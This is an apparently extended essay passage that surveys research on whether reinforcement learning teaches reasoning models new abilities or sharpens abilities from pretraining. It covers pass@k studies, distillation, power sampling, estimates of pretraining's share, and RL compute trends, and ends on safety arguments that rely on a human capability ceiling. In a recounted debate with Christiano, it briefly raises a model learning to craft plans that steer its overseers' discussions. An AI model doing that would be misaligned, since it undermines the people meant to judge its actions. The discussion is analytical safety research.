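Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on invented word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them further with GRPO on problems of various lengths. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

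On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model almost never solved problems with 15 to 20 operations, even in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, clearly improved results on the 15- to 20-operation problems, raising pass@128 by up to 42%. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't have this effect.

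Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that both sides of the dispute are right, but about different problems. They say base models were already trained on a lot of text resembling the usual mathematics and programming benchmarks, so reinforcement learning has little left to add at large k. This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern in the string experiment. But nobody outside Alibaba can check how well Qwen2.5's training text covers the benchmarks, so for real models the explanation remains a hypothesis.

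The base model also needs enough exposure to a setting in pretraining for reinforcement learning to extend its skills there. The researchers varied how often a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in the pretraining data. When it made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. When two-operation problems from the new setting made up 1%, the model could solve problems there with as many as 20 operations after reinforcement learning.

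Other experiments suggest that a model needs the separate skills first. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations when it learned the separate skills by imitation and then combined them through reinforcement learning. Imitating worked examples of the combinations gave only 10.5%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models handled more numbers than they had practiced with and produced expressions with unfamiliar structures, although some structures remained difficult.

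The separate skills aren't always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chained several small calculations, each using the previous result. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had earlier imitated examples with two parts. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because a model with no practice at chaining almost never completes a chain of three to five parts, so it has no successes to learn from, while a pair of functions is short enough to get right by chance.

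The results also depend on which tasks the model practices. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the separate skills, but training on the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills through reinforcement learning usually couldn't solve problems that needed both, because they had never trained on such problems.

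The clearest failures involve methods that are new to the model. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a different strategy from the one the model had practiced. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that learned to write programs simulating moving objects. Its success rate jumped after about 200 training steps, and it later solved 60–70% of some unfamiliar combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Its success rate on qualitatively new kinds of motion stayed near zero. These results suggest that reinforcement learning combines known steps much more easily than it finds new ones, but the models were small and the runs were short, so they don't show that it can never find a new method.

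### Knowing when to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a direction that makes the base model produce that kind of step when it is added to the model's internal activations.

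They then ran the two models side by side. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step to encourage. If this hybrid does as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and only failed to use them at the right time.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model while changing about 5–12% of the tokens. On GSM8K, the largest base model solved 69.5% of problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. When the researchers replaced the directions with random ones in two of the hybrids, performance fell below the base model's. For four models trained by distillation, the hybrids closed 11% of the gap. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation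 adds something the base model lacks.

The title somewhat overstates what the experiment shows. The researchers found the directions by training them to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the hybrid gets some help with what to write as well as when. The results were also weaker than average on harder problems. On the two competition-level benchmarks, the hybrids for the two largest models closed only 49–60% of the gap, and the rest could reflect something else that reinforcement learning taught.

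QwQ-32B was trained first to imitate demonstrations of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. It behaved more like the distilled models, with about 20% of the gap closed. Developers often train models in these two stages, so the 76% figure may not apply to most reasoning models that people use.

### How sharpening turns into creating

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 90% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. Assume that the errors are independent and that a single one ruins the solution. The effect depends on the number of steps:

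| Steps | Success at 90% per step | pass@256 at 90% per step | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | Almost 100% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 73% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 37% |
| 200 | Less than one in a billion | About one in 5 million | 13% |

A researcher using pass@k would interpret the same change in the model differently depending on the length of the problem. The base model almost always solves a 20-step problem within 256 attempts, so the researcher would conclude that training only sharpened an existing ability. If the problem had 200 steps, the researcher would conclude that training had created a new ability, because the base model would need roughly a billion attempts to have an even chance of solving it.

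Whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or brings out an existing one therefore depends partly on what counts as an ability. A model may already be able to do every step of a problem without being able to combine them into a solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts the whole solution as a new ability, and argues that training on solvable parts builds paths of reasoning that the base model didn't have. This may also partly explain why the untrained model caught up on single string functions but not on deeper combinations.

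As in the earlier six-step example, the model would have to improve on easier problems first. Real errors also aren't independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from some of them. Checking is one way training could make each step more reliable.

The argument that this question is only about wording assumes that the model already gets each step right fairly often. If a solution needs a step that the model never produces, making the other steps more reliable doesn't help. The near-zero results on new strategies look more like this case, where whether reinforcement learning can create an ability is a factual question.

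### Why a human ceiling does not follow

On the strictest reading of Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning never enables a model to solve a problem that its base model wouldn't solve in some large number of attempts. If that is right, the ceiling would be the base model's ability rather than human ability.

Suppose a proof needs five ideas, each well known in a different field, and the base model tries each idea at the right point one time in ten. It then writes the whole proof about once in 100,000 attempts, even if no mathematician knows all five fields. If reinforcement learning made this proof routine, it would have added no new ideas, but the model would reliably do something no person had done.

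Restoring the human ceiling would require evidence that even a base model's rarest successes don't exceed what people can do. None of these experiments tests this. They compare trained models with base models, mostly on problems that people wrote and can already solve. A better test would start with a new, formally checked proof by a reasoning model, such as those OpenAI published in October 2026, and measure how likely the base model was to write it. Outsiders can't do this, because OpenAI hasn't released the model.

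A low probability of success in the base model would still matter in practice, because someone has to find the one good attempt among 100,000 bad ones. Reinforcement learning uses a reward to do that search during training. But if the base model can already produce the proof, a better way of sampling from it might find the proof without further training.

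## Can systems trained only by imitation keep up?

A system that imitates only people would probably fall behind reasoning models, although the published tests use very little recorded human reasoning. A system that imitates a reasoning model's chains of thought can perform nearly as well as that model, but it still depends on the reinforcement learning used to train the model. Sampling more carefully from an unchanged base model nearly matched a modest reinforcement learning run on moderately hard mathematics problems, but did poorly on harder ones.

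### Imitating people

The fairest test keeps the base model and the problems fixed and changes only who wrote the solutions. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) did this with Google's PaLM 2 and about 5,000 questions from the MATH benchmark. One copy of the model learned from a human solution to each question, and another learned from a correct-answer solution written by PaLM 2. The second copy did better, perhaps because a model's own solutions resemble what it would write anyway. Both copies learned by imitation, but the second also benefited from a simple kind of outcome reward, because its solutions were chosen by checking their final answers.

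Full reinforcement learning may improve a model more than imitating its own checked answers does. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared the two, using GRPO as the reinforcement learning method and the same base model, problems and checker for both. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher. Three rounds of checking and imitation closed only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The comparison used a single synthetic counting task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to mathematics.

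Finished solutions leave out most of the thinking, so a record of the thinking itself might be a better thing to imitate. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former competitors to solve 50 problems and write down their thoughts in detail. The solutions averaged about 3,000 tokens. The team revised them three times, adding false starts and simpler cases, and reordering the steps to match how someone might discover them. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems:

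| Text the base model imitated | Examples | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, majority of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reasoning, four versions | 50 | 3.9–5.5% | 10.9–15.2% |
| People's reasoning, edited by a model | 50 | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| Solutions by a non-reasoning model | 2,499–4,953 | 11.5–12.3% | 14.5–14.8% |
| Chains of thought by the reasoning model QwQ | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

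Revising the human text did not help, and the first version did slightly better than the last. But 50 examples are too few to show that human reasoning is poor training data. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' differing styles made the pattern hard to learn. QwQ also belongs to the same family as the base model, so its text was probably closer to what the base model would write. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly compare that method with imitation.

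Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, do make that comparison. They took 417 old AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Training the model to imitate human solutions to these problems lowered its pass@k on new ones, but so did reinforcement learning with GRPO. Mendes and colleagues think the model trained by imitation learned to skip steps, as the human solutions did, while the one trained with GRPO overfitted to a few lucky successes. The problems were a hard case for reinforcement learning because the researchers had chosen ones the model failed to solve.

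Letting the model expand each human solution into smaller steps did help. The researchers trained it on the expanded version, with a penalty for jumping straight to known results, and pass@128 improved by up to 31%. This method doesn't require checking final answers, so it also works for proofs. It may be the best option for a developer who wants a model to learn from people without using rewards, although nobody has shown that it can replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

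### Imitating a reasoning model

A few examples from a reasoning model can greatly improve another model's results. With 20 chains of thought from QwQ, Qwen2.5-32B scored 17.1% on the same 256 problems, while a non-reasoning mathematics model more than twice its size scored 11.7%. Du and colleagues report that s1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 1,000 questions with reasoning, beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. They also list LIMO, a project with a similar "less is more" approach, among the small distilled models that compete with DeepSeek-R1.

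Twenty examples can't teach much mathematics, so the base model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Chains of thought with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones (21.2% against 19.3%), and removing phrases such as "but wait" had little effect. The model seems to have learned a way of working, which fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its abilities. But the same examples barely helped the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. *MI-Distillation* (2026) also warns that long chains of thought can be hard for small models to imitate.

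Developers have taken distillation much further with more data. Du and colleagues describe a collection of 3.2 million long solutions used for the winning entry in an AI mathematics competition. In Nvidia's programming project, imitating another model's reasoning improved the small model far more than 30 steps of direct reinforcement learning did. That run was too short to show how far direct reinforcement learning could go, but the result suggests that copying a good reasoner takes much less compute than training one by trial and error.

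These results don't show that imitating people would work. The student trains with the ordinary log loss and no reward, but it learns its useful habits by copying text from a model that has gone through reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues also tried using an ordinary model instead, prompting it to think aloud, express doubt and correct its mistakes. Training on thousands of the resulting solutions produced no clear gain over the non-reasoning baseline.

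Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) argue in *O1 Replication Journey* that a student model's abilities are also bounded by its teacher's. They distilled OpenAI's o1 models into a 72-billion-parameter model that solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. A one-problem lead over o1-preview is weak evidence that the student is better.

The bound is probably not strict, because a student can avoid some of its teacher's random errors, as the chess models did, and can make more attempts. Nvidia's system beat the best human at the 2026 IOI after a final training stage that imitated another developer's model. However, a developer that only distils will depend on others for new methods of reasoning, unless its students can discover them without rewards.

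### Sampling more carefully from a base model

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) left the base model unchanged. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole text to a power α, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. They mostly used α = 4.

Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token separately, but the result can be very different. Power sampling favors a step with one likely continuation over a step with many unlikely ones. Suppose a solution can start with step A, which leads to one possible text with a probability of 40%, or step B, which leads to six with a probability of 10% each. At a temperature of 0.25, which corresponds to α = 4, A gets a weight of 0.4⁴ and B gets 0.6⁴, so the program chooses B 84% of the time. With power sampling, B's weight is only 6 × 0.1⁴, so the program chooses A 98% of the time.

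The formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty shows what this assumes. If p(x) is the base model's probability for a text x, then

p(x)⁴ = p(x) × exp(3 log p(x)).

So power sampling targets the same distribution as ideal reinforcement learning with the base model's own log probability as the reward and β = 1/3. Because nothing checks the answer, the method helps only if more probable solutions are more often correct, and it will strengthen any mistake the model makes confidently.

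No program can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts the new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability

min(1, [p(x′)⁴ q(x | x′)] / [p(x)⁴ q(x′ | x)]),

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. If the model rewrites at temperature 1, a version half as probable as the old one has a 1 in 8 chance of replacing it, while a more probable version always does. After 10 rewrites, the model adds another block.

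Karan and Du report these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO in mathematics and beats it in programming, and unlike GRPO, it doesn't reduce the variety of solutions. But low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains on MATH500, and the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. The GRPO model was also a fairly weak baseline. Its responses averaged 671 tokens, against 600 for the base model, so it had not learned the long reasoning typical of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

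*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME, power sampling scored 9.6%, slightly below ordinary sampling at 10.0%, and reinforcement learning scored 23.1%. On the 2025 exam, power sampling improved on ordinary sampling, but no more than always choosing the most likely token did. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. This may be because it favors probable text, and once a model has begun to repeat itself, more repetition is very probable.

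The same researchers let the base model write its own answers, but wherever its most likely next token differed from that of the model trained with reinforcement learning, they used the trained model's token. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but went wrong at a small number of tokens, and sharpening its own probability distribution didn't correct them.

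### Why imitation might not be competitive

Paul Christiano expected this kind of difficulty before the first reasoning models appeared. In a 2023 comment under his own post about sharing information on language model capabilities, he described a way to build strong systems from weaker ones. A model would write out its reasoning and break problems into parts, and developers would then train it to produce the improved results more directly. This training could be done by imitation, but he thought the imitation objective would reduce performance and introduce artifacts, so the result had a very good chance of being uncompetitive.

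Christiano preferred process-based reinforcement learning. In this method, an overseer judges a proposed action, perhaps after reading a justification or hearing a debate about it. The reward doesn't depend on the action's results. He thought this was about as safe as imitation and more likely to be competitive. He guessed that it might cut the chance of a decisive competitive failure by 30%, but he still saw a good chance that developers would have to use outcomes in some way.

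The person he was debating accepted part of this but objected that if an overseer discusses a plan with many people before rating it, the plan has already had consequences, because it has influenced the discussion. A model could learn to produce plans that steer such discussions. This person also thought that a new training objective was more likely to cause problems than a larger imitator, while Christiano preferred a smaller model with process-based rewards. Christiano added that a ban on reinforcement learning would be hard to define, because a developer can get similar effects by repeatedly imitating a model's best outputs, as in the PaLM 2 experiment.

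The later evidence supports him only in part. GRPO's lead in *Is it RL or Data?* suggests that imitation can produce a weaker model than RL even when the model copies its own correct work. But GRPO used outcome rewards, so the result doesn't show that process-based rewards would do as well. The success of distillation also shows that imitation can transfer long reasoning efficiently when a good teacher exists, though finding that teacher is probably the larger problem for an imitation-only developer.

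Error accumulation is another problem. An imitator learns to continue other writers' text, but in use it has to continue its own. *Beyond Templates* (2025) and *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023) describe this mismatch. In the earlier example, a model that got 99% of its steps right completed a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. If it could notice and fix nine in ten of its errors, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Polished human solutions contain few corrections for it to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts, including their errors.

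People could record more of their thinking, but this is expensive. Mendes and colleagues cite a cost of $1,000 or more per expert solution. At $1,000 each, the 1,000 solutions in a dataset the size of s1's would cost $1 million, which a large company could easily afford, but 3.2 million solutions would cost $3.2 billion. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) adds that annotated reasoning offers no clear way to solve problems beyond the annotators' ability.

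It may be possible to reconstruct some of the missing thought. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used experts that give no reasoning for their actions, such as game engines and theorem provers. The student model proposes several chains of thought for each expert action, and training keeps those that make the model more likely to predict that action. In a robotics test, this was the only method tried that improved on copying the actions directly. Something similar might work with human decisions, though these experts were programs.

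Careful sampling needs no new records, but it takes extra computation for every answer. Power sampling with N rewrites per block, blocks of B tokens and a final text of T tokens generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With Karan and Du's settings (N = 10, B = 192) and their average of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. At DeepSeek-R1's average of 8,793 tokens on competition problems, the same settings would require about 114 times as many, or about a million tokens per answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) propose faster versions, but a faster sampler wouldn't help on problems where the base model's most probable solutions are wrong. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, but most of it happens once, during training.

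### Machine reasoning in the training text

A model trained without any reward may still learn to imitate reasoning models, because their text is now on the web. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text when it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, but ordinary web pages in the training data contained answers by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues don't say how much of the training text these answers made up. Many of the answers probably lacked long reasoning, since o1 hid its chain of thought from users. More recent web pages can contain much more long reasoning. Du and colleagues mention two released datasets of distilled solutions, one with 220,000 solutions and the other with 1.4 million.

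Zhang, Lu and colleagues found a possible trace of this in Qwen3-4B-Base. After reinforcement learning, the model consistently began its answers with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word, with no other change, raised its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers cite others who describe the word as a cue from Qwen3's training data. If that data included many careful solutions that began with "Alright", the word could prompt the base model to write a similar one. A reasoning model may well have written those solutions, but the experiment can't establish that.

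This makes recent base models a poor test of how well a model can do by imitating people. If power sampling brings out good reasoning in such a model, the model may have learned some of that reasoning from the output of another model trained with reinforcement learning. A cleaner test would compare a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common with one trained on the same amount of recent text.

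## How much of a reasoning model's competence still comes from human text?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that pretraining supplies about 95% of a model's ability to write a hard proof. But his estimate uses invented numbers, and it measures improvement over random output, which does little to explain how a model surpasses people. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training compute, about half or more in two disclosed cases. However, compute is a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning influences a model's competence, as are the number of weights that training changes and the amount of information in the rewards.

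### Counting in bits

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes asks why a language model does anything skillful. A random string of tokens would almost never be a correct proof, so something in the model's training must explain why it writes one. Byrnes answers that for current models, 99% of the explanation is that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is training after pretraining.

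He supports this with a "somewhat-made-up example" in which a prompt asks for a difficult proof. The model's chance of writing a correct one rises at each stage, including a stage of reinforcement learning on ratings by people or other models, called preference training below. Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, so a rise from p to q is worth log₂(q/p) bits:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained | Share of all bits |
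|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Preference training | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Pretraining's share is therefore 95% by his own numbers, somewhat less than 99%. His footnote on the 99% only cites the section with this example, so it adds no support.

The gap matters less than it seems, because the result depends heavily on the starting chance. A model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing one particular ten-token text, and a 10⁻²⁵⁰ chance of writing one particular 50-token text. A starting chance of 10⁻²⁴⁸ would put pretraining's share at exactly 99%. A difficult proof is usually much longer than ten tokens, so even allowing for the many ways to write it, 10⁻⁵⁰ is probably far too high, and a more realistic figure would push pretraining's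 share above 99%.

### What the bits buy

Most of those 156 bits come from learning spelling, grammar, notation and common knowledge. Byrnes's way of counting would also attribute nearly all of a mathematician's new theorem to learning to read and write. Suppose we start instead from a model that has read everything except mathematics and would write the proof once in a trillion attempts. Reading mathematics then adds 29.9 bits and the later training adds 8.2, which raises the later training's share from 5% to 22%.

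A tiny share of the bits can also determine whether a model succeeds. In the earlier 200-step example, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% took the model from almost never solving the problem to solving it 13% of the time. If each step is one particular string of ten tokens, with a starting chance of 10⁻⁵⁰, that improvement supplies only 0.14 of about 166 bits per step, less than 0.1%. If people can't solve the problem, the model exceeded human performance on it because of those few bits.

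One could also measure each stage's contribution by removing it. Without verifiable rewards, the chance of a correct proof in Byrnes's example falls from 30% to 1%, so 29 of every 30 correct proofs are lost. Without pretraining, all of them are lost, because reinforcement learning would never get a first success. These losses add up to almost 200% because the two stages depend on each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

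Byrnes's narrower conclusion holds up better. He thinks later training mostly selects among patterns that pretraining produced and seldom builds new ones. As quantitative evidence, he cites the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, though he isn't sure how far to trust them. His figure covers all of pretraining, and recent training text includes answers by other models, so the share that people supplied must be somewhat smaller.

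### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

Byrnes acknowledges that his rule of thumb could fail if training on verifiable rewards grew large enough. He repeated the claim in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, which should at least make Byrnes less certain, and that papers from before this growth may soon lose their relevance.

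The few public figures support the commenter about the trend. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford puts reinforcement learning compute at around 1% of pretraining compute for the first reasoning models, and uses 10% as an illustrative figure for OpenAI's o3. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the two had become about equal. According to the blog of the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), the software company Cursor stated that training its Composer 1.5 model after pretraining took more compute than pretraining the base model did. This may partly reflect a base model that took little compute to pretrain, and the figure can include more than reinforcement learning.

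OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish how they split training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Ord notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its best-known chart of o1's training. He guessed in October 2025 that the companies were using nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that the leading companies are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning, so its share has probably grown since.

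"Share of compute" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to chip time or to the amount of arithmetic done. In an analysis of companies' spending, the research organization Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because generating attempts uses the hardware less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that split its chip time equally between the two stages would do a third of its arithmetic in reinforcement learning.

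Byrnes later answered the objection in a reply to another commenter. When people say that reinforcement learning dominates, he wrote, they normally mean that it uses the most compute, which is very different from diluting the effects of pretraining until they no longer matter. He then described results that would confuse him. The clearest would be a well-behaved model trained by reinforcement learning with no pretraining. He would probably also be confused if a model still behaved well after so much reinforcement learning that its chains of thought were unrecognizable in any language. And he might be confused by results that the base model had only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing, even with the cleverest sampling.

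He is right that compute and influence are different, but a model could come close to meeting his last condition just by becoming more reliable. If a task has 2,200 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the task is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 11%. Sampling methods such as voting on every step might let the base model succeed too, so it would be hard to tell whether a result met the condition.

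In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the Doom Debates podcast, Byrnes still said that language models get their power mainly from imitation, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything in their data. If the formally checked proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 hold up as new results, they count against a strong version of this view, though a new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps.

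### How much of the network changes

Byrnes also argues that reinforcement learning changes a network's weights (the strengths of its connections) much less than pretraining does. He thinks most of the compute goes into generating attempts and relatively little into updating the weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, generated 512 attempts for every update.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence by comparing published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, including 86% of those in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while training on written examples left only 6–15% unchanged. The researchers then repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs with the unchanged weights frozen and got models nearly identical to the originals.

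Even a small part of a large network contains many weights. In a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, the 31.5% that changed is about 2.2 billion.

The percentages also depend on how computers store the weights. The usual format, bfloat16, rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, so a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. At the learning rate Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, a typical update is about 0.000003, 13 times too small. They found that training produced updates for about 99% of the weights at every step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small updates can add up and change the stored values later.

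*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a measure designed for this format. After reinforcement learning, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged, with the lowest figures coming from ProRL's unusually long training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise reports that more weights change as training continues. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. So the small number of changed weights is partly due to small updates and short runs, and larger runs may change most of the network.

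Pretraining seems to influence where the visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one block of the network, 55–60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. They argue that rounding alone can't explain this overlap. *Sparsity Curse* found that the changes in different runs don't point in shared directions, which is compatible with the overlap because two runs can change the same weights in different ways.

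None of this measures how much competence the changes add. A small change to a weight can have a large effect if thousands of later steps depend on it, and a large change may not improve the model.

### How much information a reward contains

In his reply about compute, Byrnes mentioned Ord's work on how little a model can learn from each reward. Ord presents this work in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from a token of text. Once the model can predict most of the text, it can learn only about 3 bits from each new token. As a rough check, Ord notes that GPT-4 has room to store about 3 bits for every token it trained on.

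A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2%, it provides 0.14 bits on average. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as the length of a typical attempt for early reasoning models, and a million for the longest tasks. Reinforcement learning then provides less than 0.0001 bits per token on a typical attempt and less than 0.000001 on the longest tasks.

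If each correctness reward carries at most one bit, the rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. Ord's figures for GPT-4 imply around 30 trillion bits from pretraining, several million times as many. The ratio is only a rough guide because these are different models, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics from this small amount of information. One explanation is that selecting among a model's existing behaviors takes few bits, which would support Byrnes's view.

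But a training signal with few bits can also produce a lot of new skill. The wins and losses in AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games contained at most 29 million bits, or 3.6 megabytes, and it had no human games to imitate. Most of its skill came from using search to compute the consequences of the rules. A language model that reasons at length and checks its work might do something similar, at least in mathematics, where results also follow from rules.

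Ord cautions that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. He also notes that the bits differ in value, since knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning deepens a model's abilities without broadening them much. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose deliberately, and it gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning, which mostly improves the skills that companies train. On this view, human text would remain the source of nearly everything else a model can do, even if reinforcement learning accounted for its best results in those skills. This hypothesis is plausible, but Ord doesn't test it.

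### Whether more reinforcement learning will shift the balance

Ord also doubts that companies can keep increasing reinforcement learning's contribution without much more computation. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. He infers that raising the score from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. This fits a later chart for o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from 26% to 88%.

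Large increases in reinforcement learning compute were practical while it was a tiny part of the total. Once it equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord adds that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. Reinforcement learning made the longer chains useful, but it helped much less at a fixed length.

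His explanation for the slow returns is incomplete. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more compute to learn each bit, every score would take 10,000 times more compute to reach, but each tenfold increase in compute would still add as many points as before. The returns per tenfold increase fall only if learning becomes less efficient during training, which could happen as attempts grow longer.

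Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that thinking longer often helps more than further training, but questions the 10,000-fold figure. That figure is based on a few points from charts with missing numbers, and training methods have probably improved since o3. In one published comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in compute. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking time.

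## Which safety arguments about imitation need a human ceiling?

Only one of the four main safety arguments about imitation needs a human ceiling on the model's output. Two others need the training to aim at human behavior, and the fourth needs people to be able to read the model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning can undermine the last three arguments even when the model performs far below human level.

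### Limited capability

The simplest argument is that causing a catastrophe would take abilities no human has, so an imitator limited to human abilities won't cause one. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (Brandes, 2024; AGI is artificial general intelligence) makes the more cautious argument that learning to mimic text by human-level minds puts only weak pressure on a model to surpass them. Brandes accepts larger systems that combine many calls to such a model, because each call still serves only to produce a good next token.

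This argument needs a ceiling on output, since a model affects the world only through its output. A ceiling on prediction is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, because either ceiling can hold without the other. But a ceiling on output may not last if the model is trained further. In the chess experiment by Jiao and colleagues, retraining a single layer brought out good moves that imitation had hidden, and a little further training might also bring out more dangerous abilities.

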